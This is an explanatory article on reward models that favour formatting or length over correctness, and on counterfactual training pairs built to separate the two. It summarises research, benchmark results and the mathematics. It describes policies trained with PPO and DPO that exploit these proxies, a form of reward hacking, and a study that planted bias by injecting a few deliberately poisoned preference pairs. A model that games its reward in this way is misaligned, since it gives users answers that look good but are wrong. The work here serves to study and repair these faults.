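# Counterfactual training pairs that separate formatting from correctness in reward models

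## What is a counterfactual training pair, and what fault is it meant to repair?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that scores the answer. Developers of chat systems use it in place of human judges because people cannot rate the millions of answers that a language model produces during training. According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), developers usually build a reward model by copying an existing language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and training the copy on records of which answers people preferred.

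Those records are preference pairs. A labeller (a paid worker, an ordinary user or another language model) sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one, which is labelled "chosen". The other is labelled "rejected". The record usually doesn't include the reason for the choice.

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which goes back to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and m for the margin: the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The margin gives a probability that the chosen answer wins:

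P(chosen wins) = exp r(x, chosen) / [exp r(x, chosen) + exp r(x, rejected)] = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The loss on the pair is −log P, which equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives 88% and 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 12% and 2.13, so training adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a bonus added equally to both has no effect. The model can lower the loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether sound arithmetic or a bulleted list.

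The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which developers generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The more consequential use is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts a language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Both methods favor whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

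In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from PPO remained after accounting for answer length. They grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared rewards within each bin. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human labels, PPO increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and 2% of the reward gain remained among answers of similar length. The figure was 27% on a set of synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. They also trained a policy with PPO using length alone as the reward. On WebGPT, that policy beat its starting point in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. Singhal and colleagues concede that the simulated judges may themselves favour longer answers, but the result still reflects poorly on the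 reward model.

### One question, four answers

The question "How many days does February 2100 have?" is easy to get wrong with confidence. The correct answer is 28, because although 2100 is divisible by 4, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

| | Plain | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | February 2100 has 28 days. | **Answer: 28 days** • 2100 is a century year • Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them • February therefore has **28** days |
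| **Wrong** | February 2100 has 29 days. | **Answer: 29 days** • 4 divides 2100 • Years that 4 divides are leap years • February therefore has **29** days |

The fault occurs when a reward model scores the formatted wrong answer above the plain correct one. If it scores them 1.8 and 1.0, the correct answer's margin is −0.8, which gives it a 31% chance of being preferred. Best-of-N sampling between the two would return the wrong answer, 29.

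A counterfactual pair starts from one of these answers and changes a single property. Take the formatted wrong answer and rewrite only its substance, so that 28 replaces 29 and the rule about 400 replaces the rule about 4. The bold type and the bullets stay. Label the new version as chosen and the old one as rejected. Whatever bonus the reward model gives to bullets, both answers now collect it and it cancels in the margin. Short of spotting some trace of the rewriting, the model can lower its loss on this pair only by telling a right answer from a wrong one. (Other pairs hold the substance fixed and vary the formatting, or set a plain correct answer against a formatted wrong one.)

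That pair does not directly reduce the bonus for bullets, though. Removing that bonus is a separate repair from teaching the model to judge correctness, because a model could lower its loss on the pair that prefers a plain "28" to a formatted "29" just by learning to penalize bullets, without getting any better at leap years.

### How little data it takes to create the fault

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how readily a reward model learns to favour formatting. The team first tested existing judges on patterns such as bold type, lists, emojis and links. For each pattern, they collected 200 answers that had it, made a copy of each without it, and recorded which version each judge favoured. An unbiased judge would favour the version with the pattern about 50% of the time. FsfairX-LLaMA3, a widely used open reward model, favoured the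 bold version 95.5% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 89.5% of the time. A judge biased toward one pattern was not always biased toward others. ArmoRM, another reward model, favoured bold in 98% of pairs but was neutral on lists.

They then created the bias on purpose, starting with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4 labels, after deleting every sample that contained the pattern under study. To these they added a small number of pairs made in the same way as the test pairs. Each pair had one answer with the pattern and the same answer without it, and the formatted version was always the chosen one. Before any pairs were added, the reward model favoured lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the dataset, raised that to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. The model favoured bold type 57.5% of the time even with every bold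 sample removed from training. This rate rose more slowly at first, to 61% with 0.14% added and then to 88% with 0.7%.

These injected pairs are also counterfactual pairs, since only one property varies within each, but their labels are harmful. About 500 among 70,000 examples are enough to shift the model a long way, which gives some hope that a modest number of well-labelled pairs could shift it back. Repair may be harder, though, because Zhang and colleagues planted a bias where there was little competing evidence, while corrective pairs have to work against a dataset that keeps reinforcing the bias.

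With a reward model that had both biases, best-of-N sampling raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% as N grew from 1 to 256, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a policy that used bold in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%, and trained it with PPO and with DPO (direct preference optimization), which here trains the policy on its own best- and worst-scoring answers.

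| Policy | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Grade-school maths (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 27.0 | 76.9 | 10.2 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 79.4 | 21.4 |
| DPO, repeated on fresh answers | 26.9 | 55.6 | 80.5 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 73.6 | 28.8 |

The last column is the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, after a statistical correction for length. This win rate tripled under repeated DPO, while maths scores changed by less than four points and scores on a coding test hardly changed. Some of the gain may be real improvement in chat, but the correction doesn't account for bold type, which GPT-4 strongly prefers.

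The abstract's figure of "less than 1%" biased data applies to the single-pattern injections, but the reward model behind this table was trained with 0.7% bold pairs plus 1.4% list pairs. The injection was also hardly necessary to produce heavy use of bold. Another team's reference policy, trained by repeated DPO against a reward model fitted to a larger collection of ordinary preference data, used bold in 41.5% of its answers.

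Zhang and colleagues tried removing every training pair with bold or lists. This brought both biases close to 50%, but it discarded 57% of the training data, and the resulting reward model's score on the harder chat questions of a standard benchmark fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. These losses explain the interest in adding pairs instead.

### Four benchmarks

The standard benchmark is RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. The items fall into four sections: Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and near-miss answers), Safety, and Reasoning (maths and code). RewardBench is still popular, but *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance on it as close to saturation.

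RewardBench also has a formatting fault. In every maths item the chosen answer puts its result in a LaTeX box and the rejected answer puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can score well by recognising the box. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Their benchmark applies 28 such changes to RewardBench items, including paraphrases, typos, stray quotation marks and compressed code. The changes should not affect which answer ranks higher, and the benchmark measures how many points of accuracy a model loses. Of the seven conventional reward models they tested, the one that led on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

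*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the score gaps among correct answers should be no larger than the gap between correct and wrong answers. Across 113 reward models, the overall benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. It was a much rougher guide to results in PPO, where most decent reward models produced similar policies and a high scorer could do badly if it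 came from a different base model than the policy.

Unlike these three, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) systematically sets style against correctness, and it matters most for counterfactual pairs. For most pairs, one model, GPT-4o, wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, so that a reward model could not score well by recognising the stronger writer. An uncensored model wrote the harmful answers to dangerous requests. The errors can be small. In one example, the only change is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and a reward model scored the two versions 4.47 and 4.48. A longer version with the same error got 4.66.

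Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold). Matching every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, which form three splits.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
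| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Easy pairs the correct answer has the richer style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the wrong answer has the richer style. For example, a correct answer of 28 in plain text and a wrong answer of 29 with formatting would be a Hard pair.

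The separation of style from substance is imperfect. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising, and in the chat section they average 40 tokens, compared with about 350 for the detailed ones. A long wrong answer may therefore contain much true information that the short correct answer leaves out. Emojis, tone and jargon are not varied.

### How to read the splits

The gap between Easy and Hard measures how much a reward model relies on style. Normal measures how well it detects substance, because the style bonus cancels out there. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted each existing training pair for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, without adding new ones. The table compares their result with those of two of the models that Liu and colleagues scored.

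| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |

Skywork led the original ranking but scored below chance on Hard. The reweighting gained 14.2 points on Hard but lost 14.0 on Easy and 1.5 on Normal. The model relies on style far less than before but is no better at finding the right answer. This trade-off is common. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that the earlier debiasing methods it compared consistently lost accuracy on Easy while gaining it on Hard.

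Even a gain on Hard that exceeds the loss on Easy doesn't show that a reward model has become more sensitive to substance. Suppose the margin on each pair is a content part plus a style bonus of 0.7 on Easy, zero on Normal and −0.7 on Hard, and the content part follows a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1. Accuracy is then 90% on Easy, 73% on Normal and 46% on Hard, not far from Skywork's figures. Removing only the bonus brings all three splits to 73%. Hard gains 27 points, Easy loses 18 and the overall average rises by 3, although the content part of every margin is unchanged. Only a rise on Normal would be good evidence of greater sensitivity to substance.

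A negative gap, as with SOLAR, means that the model gives the richer style a lower score. Such gaps are no longer rare. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An old model showed the familiar preference for length. It performed at chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually ranked the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several of the newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove this preference, were more likely to rank the correct answer below the incorrect one when the correct answer was padded.

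## Why can ordinary preference data fail to separate formatting from correctness?

When the formatted answers in a preference dataset are also the correct ones, a reward model that gives a bonus for formatting and one that gives a penalty for it can fit the data equally well. The labels favour answers that are both formatted and correct, so they cannot be used to work out how much each property contributes to the preference. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Both explanations predict the same observations, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

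### The proposition and its proof

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built RM-Bench, state the problem formally in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"). They divide the possible influences on a label C into two quantities. The contextual signal S measures how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other, so it depends on the prompt and both answers. The context-free artifact A depends only on the answers and covers things like length, bold type and stock openings. Their proposition is that ordinary reward-model training cannot always determine whether A has any causal effect on C.

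The proof is an example. Let the probability that the first answer wins be σ(βₛS + βₐA + α), where σ turns a margin into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry loss. The artifact has no effect if βₐ = 0 and a real effect if βₐ = 1. Now suppose that S and A are perfectly correlated, so that A = kS + d for some positive k. Then

βₛS + α = (βₛ − k)S + A + (α − d)

The left side gives the artifact a weight of 0, and the right side gives it a weight of 1. The two sides are equal for every pair in the data, so they produce the same probabilities and the same loss.

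The proposition is limited to "not always" because perfect correlation is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues also give a milder example, in which 80% of winning answers are longer and a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In their own training data of 700,000 pairs, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer.

### A worked case

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as a·c + b·f, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 for a plain one. Suppose also that every original pair compares a correct, formatted answer with a wrong, plain one, and that the correct answer wins 80% of the time. The two scores differ by a + b, and the loss is lowest when a + b = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386.

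The data determine only the sum a + b. A model with a = 1.386 and b = 0 scores correctness alone, and a model with a = 0 and b = 1.386 scores formatting alone, yet their losses are identical. Their predictions differ only on pairs that the data lack, such as the correct but plain "28" against the wrong but formatted "29" in the leap-year example. The margin there is a − b, so the first model gives the correct answer an 80% probability of being preferred, and the second gives it 20%. With both weights at 0.693, the probability is 50%.

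In practice, the split depends on training. Gradient descent, which fits the model step by step, raises each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature registers in the input. If the weights start at zero, two equally strong features contribute equally to the margin. If formatting registers three times as strongly as correctness, it supplies nine-tenths of the margin, and the correct plain answer wins only 25% of the time. Bold type is plausibly easier for a language model to detect than a mistaken rule about century years, so the even split may be optimistic.

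Suppose the data also includes opposed pairs, each with a correct plain answer and a wrong formatted one, and the correct answer is preferred 80% of the time. These pairs add a second equation, a − b = 1.386. The only solution to both equations is a = 1.386 and b = 0, so formatting no longer earns a bonus. If training reaches the optimum, the number of opposed pairs doesn't affect this solution, but in a single pass through the data, a small number may not move the weights far enough.

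This result holds only if the correct answer wins as often in the added pairs as the correct, formatted answer does in the original ones. If the correct answer wins 90% of the added pairs, a − b rises to ln 9 = 2.197, which gives a = 1.79 and b = −0.41. The model then penalises formatting, and between a plain and a formatted answer that are both correct, it favours the plain one 60% of the time. If the correct answer wins 100% of the added pairs, there is no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as a − b grows. The original pairs hold a + b near 1.386, so a rises and b falls until training stops.

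Such a mismatch is likely because people who compare ordinary answers often disagree, whereas a developer who plants an error in an answer knows which version is worse. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic. If the original pairs in the worked case went the expected way 63% of the time instead of 80%, and the opposed pairs did so 90% of the time, b would fall to −0.83, twice the earlier penalty.

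Pairs with matching formatting can have the same effect. When a correct answer and a wrong one are both formatted, b cancels and the margin is a. If the correct answer wins 90% of these pairs, a settles at 2.20. The original pairs still require a + b = 1.386, so b must fall to −0.81.

A tie pair consists of two equally correct answers, one formatted and one plain, labeled as equally good. Its loss is −½[log σ(b) + log σ(−b)], which is lowest at b = 0, so tie pairs pull b back toward 0. Tie pairs and the original pairs are enough to solve the problem without opposed pairs. When the data also includes opposed pairs that the correct answer always wins, tie pairs stop b from falling endlessly, and it settles at a value that depends on how many ties there are. The last two rows of the table assume as many opposed pairs as original ones.

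| Pairs added to the original ones | a | b | Correct plain beats wrong formatted | Formatted beats plain, both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, even split | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 67% |
| Opposed, correctness wins 80% | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Opposed, correctness wins 90% | 1.79 | −0.41 | 90% | 40% |
| Matching formatting, correctness wins 90% | 2.20 | −0.81 | 95% | 31% |
| Ties only | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
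| Opposed at 100%, one tie for each | 2.29 | −0.48 | 94% | 38% |
| Opposed at 100%, five ties for each | 2.21 | −0.14 | 91% | 47% |

The row that penalizes formatting most heavily also has the best result for correct plain answers against wrong formatted ones, which is the comparison the Hard split of RM-Bench measures. Anyone who tuned a reward model on Hard accuracy alone would pick that row. A real reward model has far more than two weights and can treat added pairs differently from original ones, so the table indicates the direction of each effect but gives little information about its size.

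### Strong but imperfect correlation

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) adapt a condition from causal inference that they call latent positivity, which requires every combination of the underlying features to have some chance of appearing in the data. Separating the features' effects takes a lot of data when a combination is rare and is impossible when it never appears. In linear regression on two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, which is about 1.6 times at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 times at 0.9.

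Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the UltraFeedback dataset, which scores each answer for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and used it to label every pair. They trained the reward models on only the text and the labels. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

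| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in testing (%) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in testing (%) | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Accuracy on familiar data fell by less than two points across the whole range, while accuracy on the reversed data fell by almost seven. A developer who tests on held-out ordinary data would therefore see almost nothing wrong. The natural correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the 0.6 column is close to normal practice. Both features concern substance rather than style, so the same confusion can arise without formatting. A reward model that ignores bullets could still reward obedience to instructions in place of truth.

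A second experiment tested whether better model design can make up for missing combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated labellers who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness and so wrote different kinds of prompt. They trained three designs of reward model, one with an extra component to remove information about the prompt type from its internal representation. When the labeller's goal always matched the prompt type, all three scored just below 55% on mismatched cases. All three improved as mismatched cases entered the training data, and the design with the extra component then did better than the others. They conclude that architectural changes have inherent limits and recommend collecting data with deliberately controlled features. Counterfactual pairs are one way to collect such data.

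### Three causal graphs

Teams that build counterfactual pairs often start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. These teams differ in where they draw the boundary between style and substance on their graphs.

In the RRM graph, arrows run from the prompt and the answers to the contextual signal S, from the answers alone to the artifact A, and from S to the label. The disputed arrow runs from A to the label. Liu and colleagues assume that S and A together capture everything that affects the label, and that the statistical independences in the data are exactly those the graph implies. If the disputed arrow is absent, A carries no further information about the label once S is known. S depends on the prompt and A does not, so developers can expose artifacts by moving answers to other prompts, without naming any style.

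Treating properties of the answer alone as artifacts and properties that depend on the prompt as signal gives awkward results. The claim that 2100 is a leap year is false whatever the prompt, so it would count as an artifact. Whether a numbered list suits a request depends on the prompt, so that would count as signal. Liu and colleagues also claim that training on the original and added pairs together removes the arrow from the artifact A to the label, because such an arrow would contradict the labels on the added pairs. That argument holds for the added pairs but not for the mixture, because the original pairs stay in the training data with any dependence on style they already had.

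Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, distinguish causal attributes such as factuality and relevance, which determine an answer's true quality, from spurious attributes such as length and formatting, which only accompany it. They assume that spurious attributes have no bearing on the true reward once the question and the causal attributes are known. They also assume that the link from causal attributes to reward would stay the same with different labellers or a different answer generator, while the correlations with style might change. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the causal attributes but needs no list of the spurious ones, which can be numerous and unknown.

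A theorem supports training on pairs that each change one causal attribute. Under its assumptions, the error in the estimated reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so a thousand unknown styles would add only a little more error than a hundred. These assumptions are demanding. They require that attributes are either present or absent, the true reward has a simple mathematical form, each edit flips exactly one causal attribute, and no causal attribute influences a spurious one. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that causal and spurious attributes can influence each other. For instance, adding a missing explanation makes an answer longer, which breaks the last condition.

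*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses a narrower graph, in which content and length jointly produce the answer, the answer determines the reward, and content and length may influence each other. Natural pairs cannot isolate length because of this mutual influence, since longer answers usually contain more content. Kim and colleagues assume that an answer splits approximately into content and length, and that a rewriter can change one while preserving the other. They also assume that when two answers are about equally long, any preference between them reflects the quality of their content. The graph omits bold type, so if two answers have the same length and one is full of bold type, a preference for that one would be counted as a judgement about content. Kim and colleagues concede that the clean separation of content and length is an assumption,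 and suggest adding factors such as tone.

The graphs also differ on whether the labellers themselves like the style. In Crome's graph, the true reward ignores style, and the problem comes from correlation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw an arrow straight from the spurious factor to the human label, because labellers may really favour long or flattering answers. If labellers give formatting a true weight of 0.4, a dataset with every combination of correctness and formatting would estimate b at 0.4. The estimate would be accurate, but the bias would remain, which is why Wang and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind will not remove it. A developer who adds pairs with their own labels is overruling the labellers in this case. Whether they should depends on whether the labellers' preference for formatting is a mistake.

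### Counterfactual invariance

The usual formal goal comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be a variable that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

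apart from cases with probability zero. If Z is formatting, a reward model meets this standard when it gives the formatted and plain versions of every answer the same score. In the worked case, that means b = 0. A model that gives every answer a score of 7 also meets the standard, so invariance to style is no evidence of sensitivity to substance.

Invariance can also exclude useful information, because an invariant predictor may use only the parts of the text that Z does not influence. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, where Z is the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may find the detail helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore that detail, even if the detail predicts helpfulness in every setting.

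They prove that the best invariant predictor is not always the one that performs best under the worst possible shift in the correlation between Z and the label. The two coincide when the association is purely spurious, which roughly means that the parts of the text that Z influences reveal nothing more about the label once Z and the rest of the text are known. The theorem has other technical conditions, including that no value of Z completely determines the label. For formatting, the association is purely spurious if bullets never improve an answer by making it easier to follow. That is an empirical claim, and it is probably false for some requests.

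When invariance is the right goal, counterfactual pairs have an advantage over penalties on statistical dependence between score and style, because training on pairs can enforce invariance directly. The penalties encourage a pattern of independence that invariance implies, but a model can show that pattern without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues warn that counterfactual pairs are hard to obtain for text and that models may not generalise well from them.

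A proof by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, helps explain that warning. They show that, under certain conditions, pairs of examples with the same content and different style are enough to recover the content in some equivalent form. In the proof, "content" means whatever the editing leaves unchanged, so if a set of tie pairs adds and removes bullets but never touches emojis, emojis count as content.

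### Is style really a nuisance?

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to a label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation words. A model should ignore the punctuation but must take the negation into account. Formatting seems to be a mixture of both. A numbered list suits assembly instructions but not a letter of condolence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make a similar point about length and jargon. A good summary is more concise than a good story, and medical experts may prefer jargon that other readers may not.

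Readers cite formatting as a merit. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers, and on a fifth of the trials secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One praised the substituted answer because it "provides a clear list of steps", although the answer they had chosen contained no such list. This remark is decent evidence that people think lists are good, but it does little to show that lists determine what they choose.

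One reply to the objection is to require less than full invariance to formatting. A reward model scores a correct plain answer above a wrong formatted one if a exceeds b, even when b is positive. With a = 1.8 and b = 0.3, the correct plain answer wins 82% of the time, and formatting can still decide between two correct answers. The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 similarly allows small score gaps between correct answers. A developer with this goal would use opposed pairs and avoid tie pairs, which train the model to give formatting no weight.

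This works well enough for ranking a fixed set of answers. It works less well in reinforcement learning, because a policy can easily add bold type to every answer, while getting more answers right is difficult. Any positive b encourages the policy to add formatting, so a developer might reasonably insist on b = 0 in training even while believing that good formatting has some value.

Crome's framework also allows clarity to count as a causal attribute, so that a list earns credit only when it makes the answer clearer. This assigns credit correctly, but it relies on the reward model to judge clarity without using the presence of a list as a proxy. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which associations are spurious in each application. That seems right, and it means that a causal graph alone cannot settle the question.

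A developer who is sure that style is a nuisance still has to change it without changing anything else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how this can go wrong. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one case the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and someone who simply compared the two versions would attribute the two-point increase to the opening letter.

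Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original opening, and compare the two rewrites. In this example both score −5.6, so the method correctly finds that the opening letter has no effect. The method works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and if those changes add to the score independently of the attribute under study. This is doubtful for formatting. Turning a paragraph into bullets tends to drop words such as "because" and "unless", and turning the bullets back into a paragraph may not restore them. Srivastava and colleagues also worry about this, and for their tie pairs they favour a method that avoids rewriting for style.

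Reber and colleagues also use double rewriting to question how large the original bias is. For several leading reward models, simply comparing longer and shorter answers suggested a much larger effect of length than their method did, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Their argument is stronger against correlations in natural data than against Zhang and colleagues' tests of bold type and lists, which compared each answer with a reformatted copy of itself.

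### Length still matters when the labels are random

An experiment that Wu published in March 2026 suggests that the data are only part of the problem. Wu trained small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected labels on a random share of the pairs, from none to half. Wu then measured how closely the models' scores on 17,104 test answers followed the answers' length.

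| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of length and score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The paper's headline rise from 0.16 to 0.39 mixes two measures. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which uses the actual scores, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation rises up to 30% and then drops back to where it began.

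Swapping a share s of the labels at random multiplies the association between any feature and the label by 1 − 2s, which is 0.4 when s is 30%. Length and correctness lose the same proportion, so the noise doesn't make length more predictive relative to correctness. The rise most likely happens because length is simple enough to learn from weak evidence, while the qualities that make an answer good are not.

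At 50%, every label is random and contains no information about length or anything else. The expected loss on such a pair is −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where m is the margin, which is the same as the loss on a tie pair. This loss is lowest when the model gives all answers the same score. Wu's models came close to this, with scores bunched near zero, but the small remaining differences correlated with length (Spearman correlation 0.39). The labels cannot have caused this correlation. It could come from the base model's earlier training, from the architecture, or from stopping before the scores became fully equal. Comparing these models with an untrained scoring layer would help distinguish these explanations.

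Preference data therefore contain a correlation between style and quality, and the reward model already tends to use it. Balancing the labels would remove the correlation but not that tendency. The result at 50% also weakly suggests that tie pairs may shrink a style's effect on the reward without removing the ranking it produces. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking. A small remaining bonus for length does no harm when a correct answer scores far above a wrong one, but it could still decide which answer is selected when their scores are otherwise nearly equal.

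## How are the pairs written, labelled and checked?

Ordinary preference data lack certain combinations of style and correctness, so developers create the missing ones, usually by having a language model rewrite one answer in an existing pair. The table gives an example of each kind of pair, based on the February 2100 answers, where 28 is correct and 29 is wrong. The last column gives the difference between the two answers' scores in the worked case, where correctness adds *a* to a score and formatting adds *b*.

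| Kind of pair | First answer | Second answer | Label | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style added to the wrong answer | Plain 28 | Formatted 29, rewritten from plain 29 | First is better | a − b |
| Style stripped from the correct answer | Plain 28, rewritten from formatted 28 | Formatted 29 | First is better | a − b |
| Content damaged, style constant | Formatted 28 | Formatted 29, rewritten from formatted 28 | First is better | a |
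| Content constant, style varied | Formatted 28 | Plain 28, rewritten from formatted 28 | Tie | b |
| Answers borrowed from another prompt | Formatted 28, as a reply to "Who wrote *Emma*?" | Plain 29, as a reply to the same question | Tie | b |

Adding style to the wrong answer directly targets the fault, but the model can also satisfy such a pair by learning to penalize bullets, because the pair has no correct answer that uses them.

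Stripping style from the correct answer produces the same score gap, so it teaches the reward model the same thing and has the same limitation. The practical difference is that the rewritten answer is now the chosen one. But if the wrong answer was already plain, both answers end up plain and the score gap is *a*, so formatting no longer affects the comparison.

Adding errors to an answer while keeping its style teaches the reward model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, at least for the kinds of mistakes the rewriter makes, but it doesn't change the bonus the model gives to bullets. The edit can also correct an error, as when 28 replaced 29 in the formatted answer earlier, and the edited version is then labelled as chosen.

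Tie pairs with constant content teach a reward model that bullets add nothing when two answers agree, without teaching it anything about leap years. Srivastava and colleagues describe a less obvious way to make these pairs, by rewriting the content of the worse answer to match the better one while keeping its style. For example, the formatted answer of 29 becomes a formatted answer of 28, which ties with the plain answer of 28. They concede that the content matches only approximately.

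Borrowed answers need no rewriting. Neither answer is about *Emma*, so any preference between them must come from style or something else irrelevant, including styles nobody has identified. But a reward model could learn to score all off-topic answers alike and still favour bullets in answers that address the question. The two-weight model in the worked case can't do this, but a real reward model can. Developers can also pair a borrowed answer with a proper one and label the borrowed one as rejected. This teaches the model to prefer relevant answers, but relevance is an easy standard to meet.

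### The loss for a tie

The tie loss from the worked case, L_tie(m) = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)] for a score gap of m, is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the two possible labels. A developer whose software has no option for ties can therefore enter the pair twice, once in each order, with each copy at half weight. The loss rises from 0.69 at m = 0 to 1.13 at m = ±2.

The slope of the tie loss is σ(m) − ½, where m is the reward gap. It is 0.38 at a gap of 2 but only 0.05 at a gap of 0.2, a tenth as steep as the slope for a preference pair with a margin of zero. Tie pairs should therefore cut a large style bonus quickly but have little effect on a small one, especially if other pairs in the data push the bonus up. This may partly explain why the reward models that Wu trained on random labels still ranked answers by length.

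The full training loss adds the two kinds of pair together:

L = Σ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) over preference pairs + λ Σ L_tie(m) over tie pairs

Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. In their paper, the tie term has a minus sign before it, which must be a misprint, since it would train the model to push the scores of tied answers apart.

### From source pair to training set

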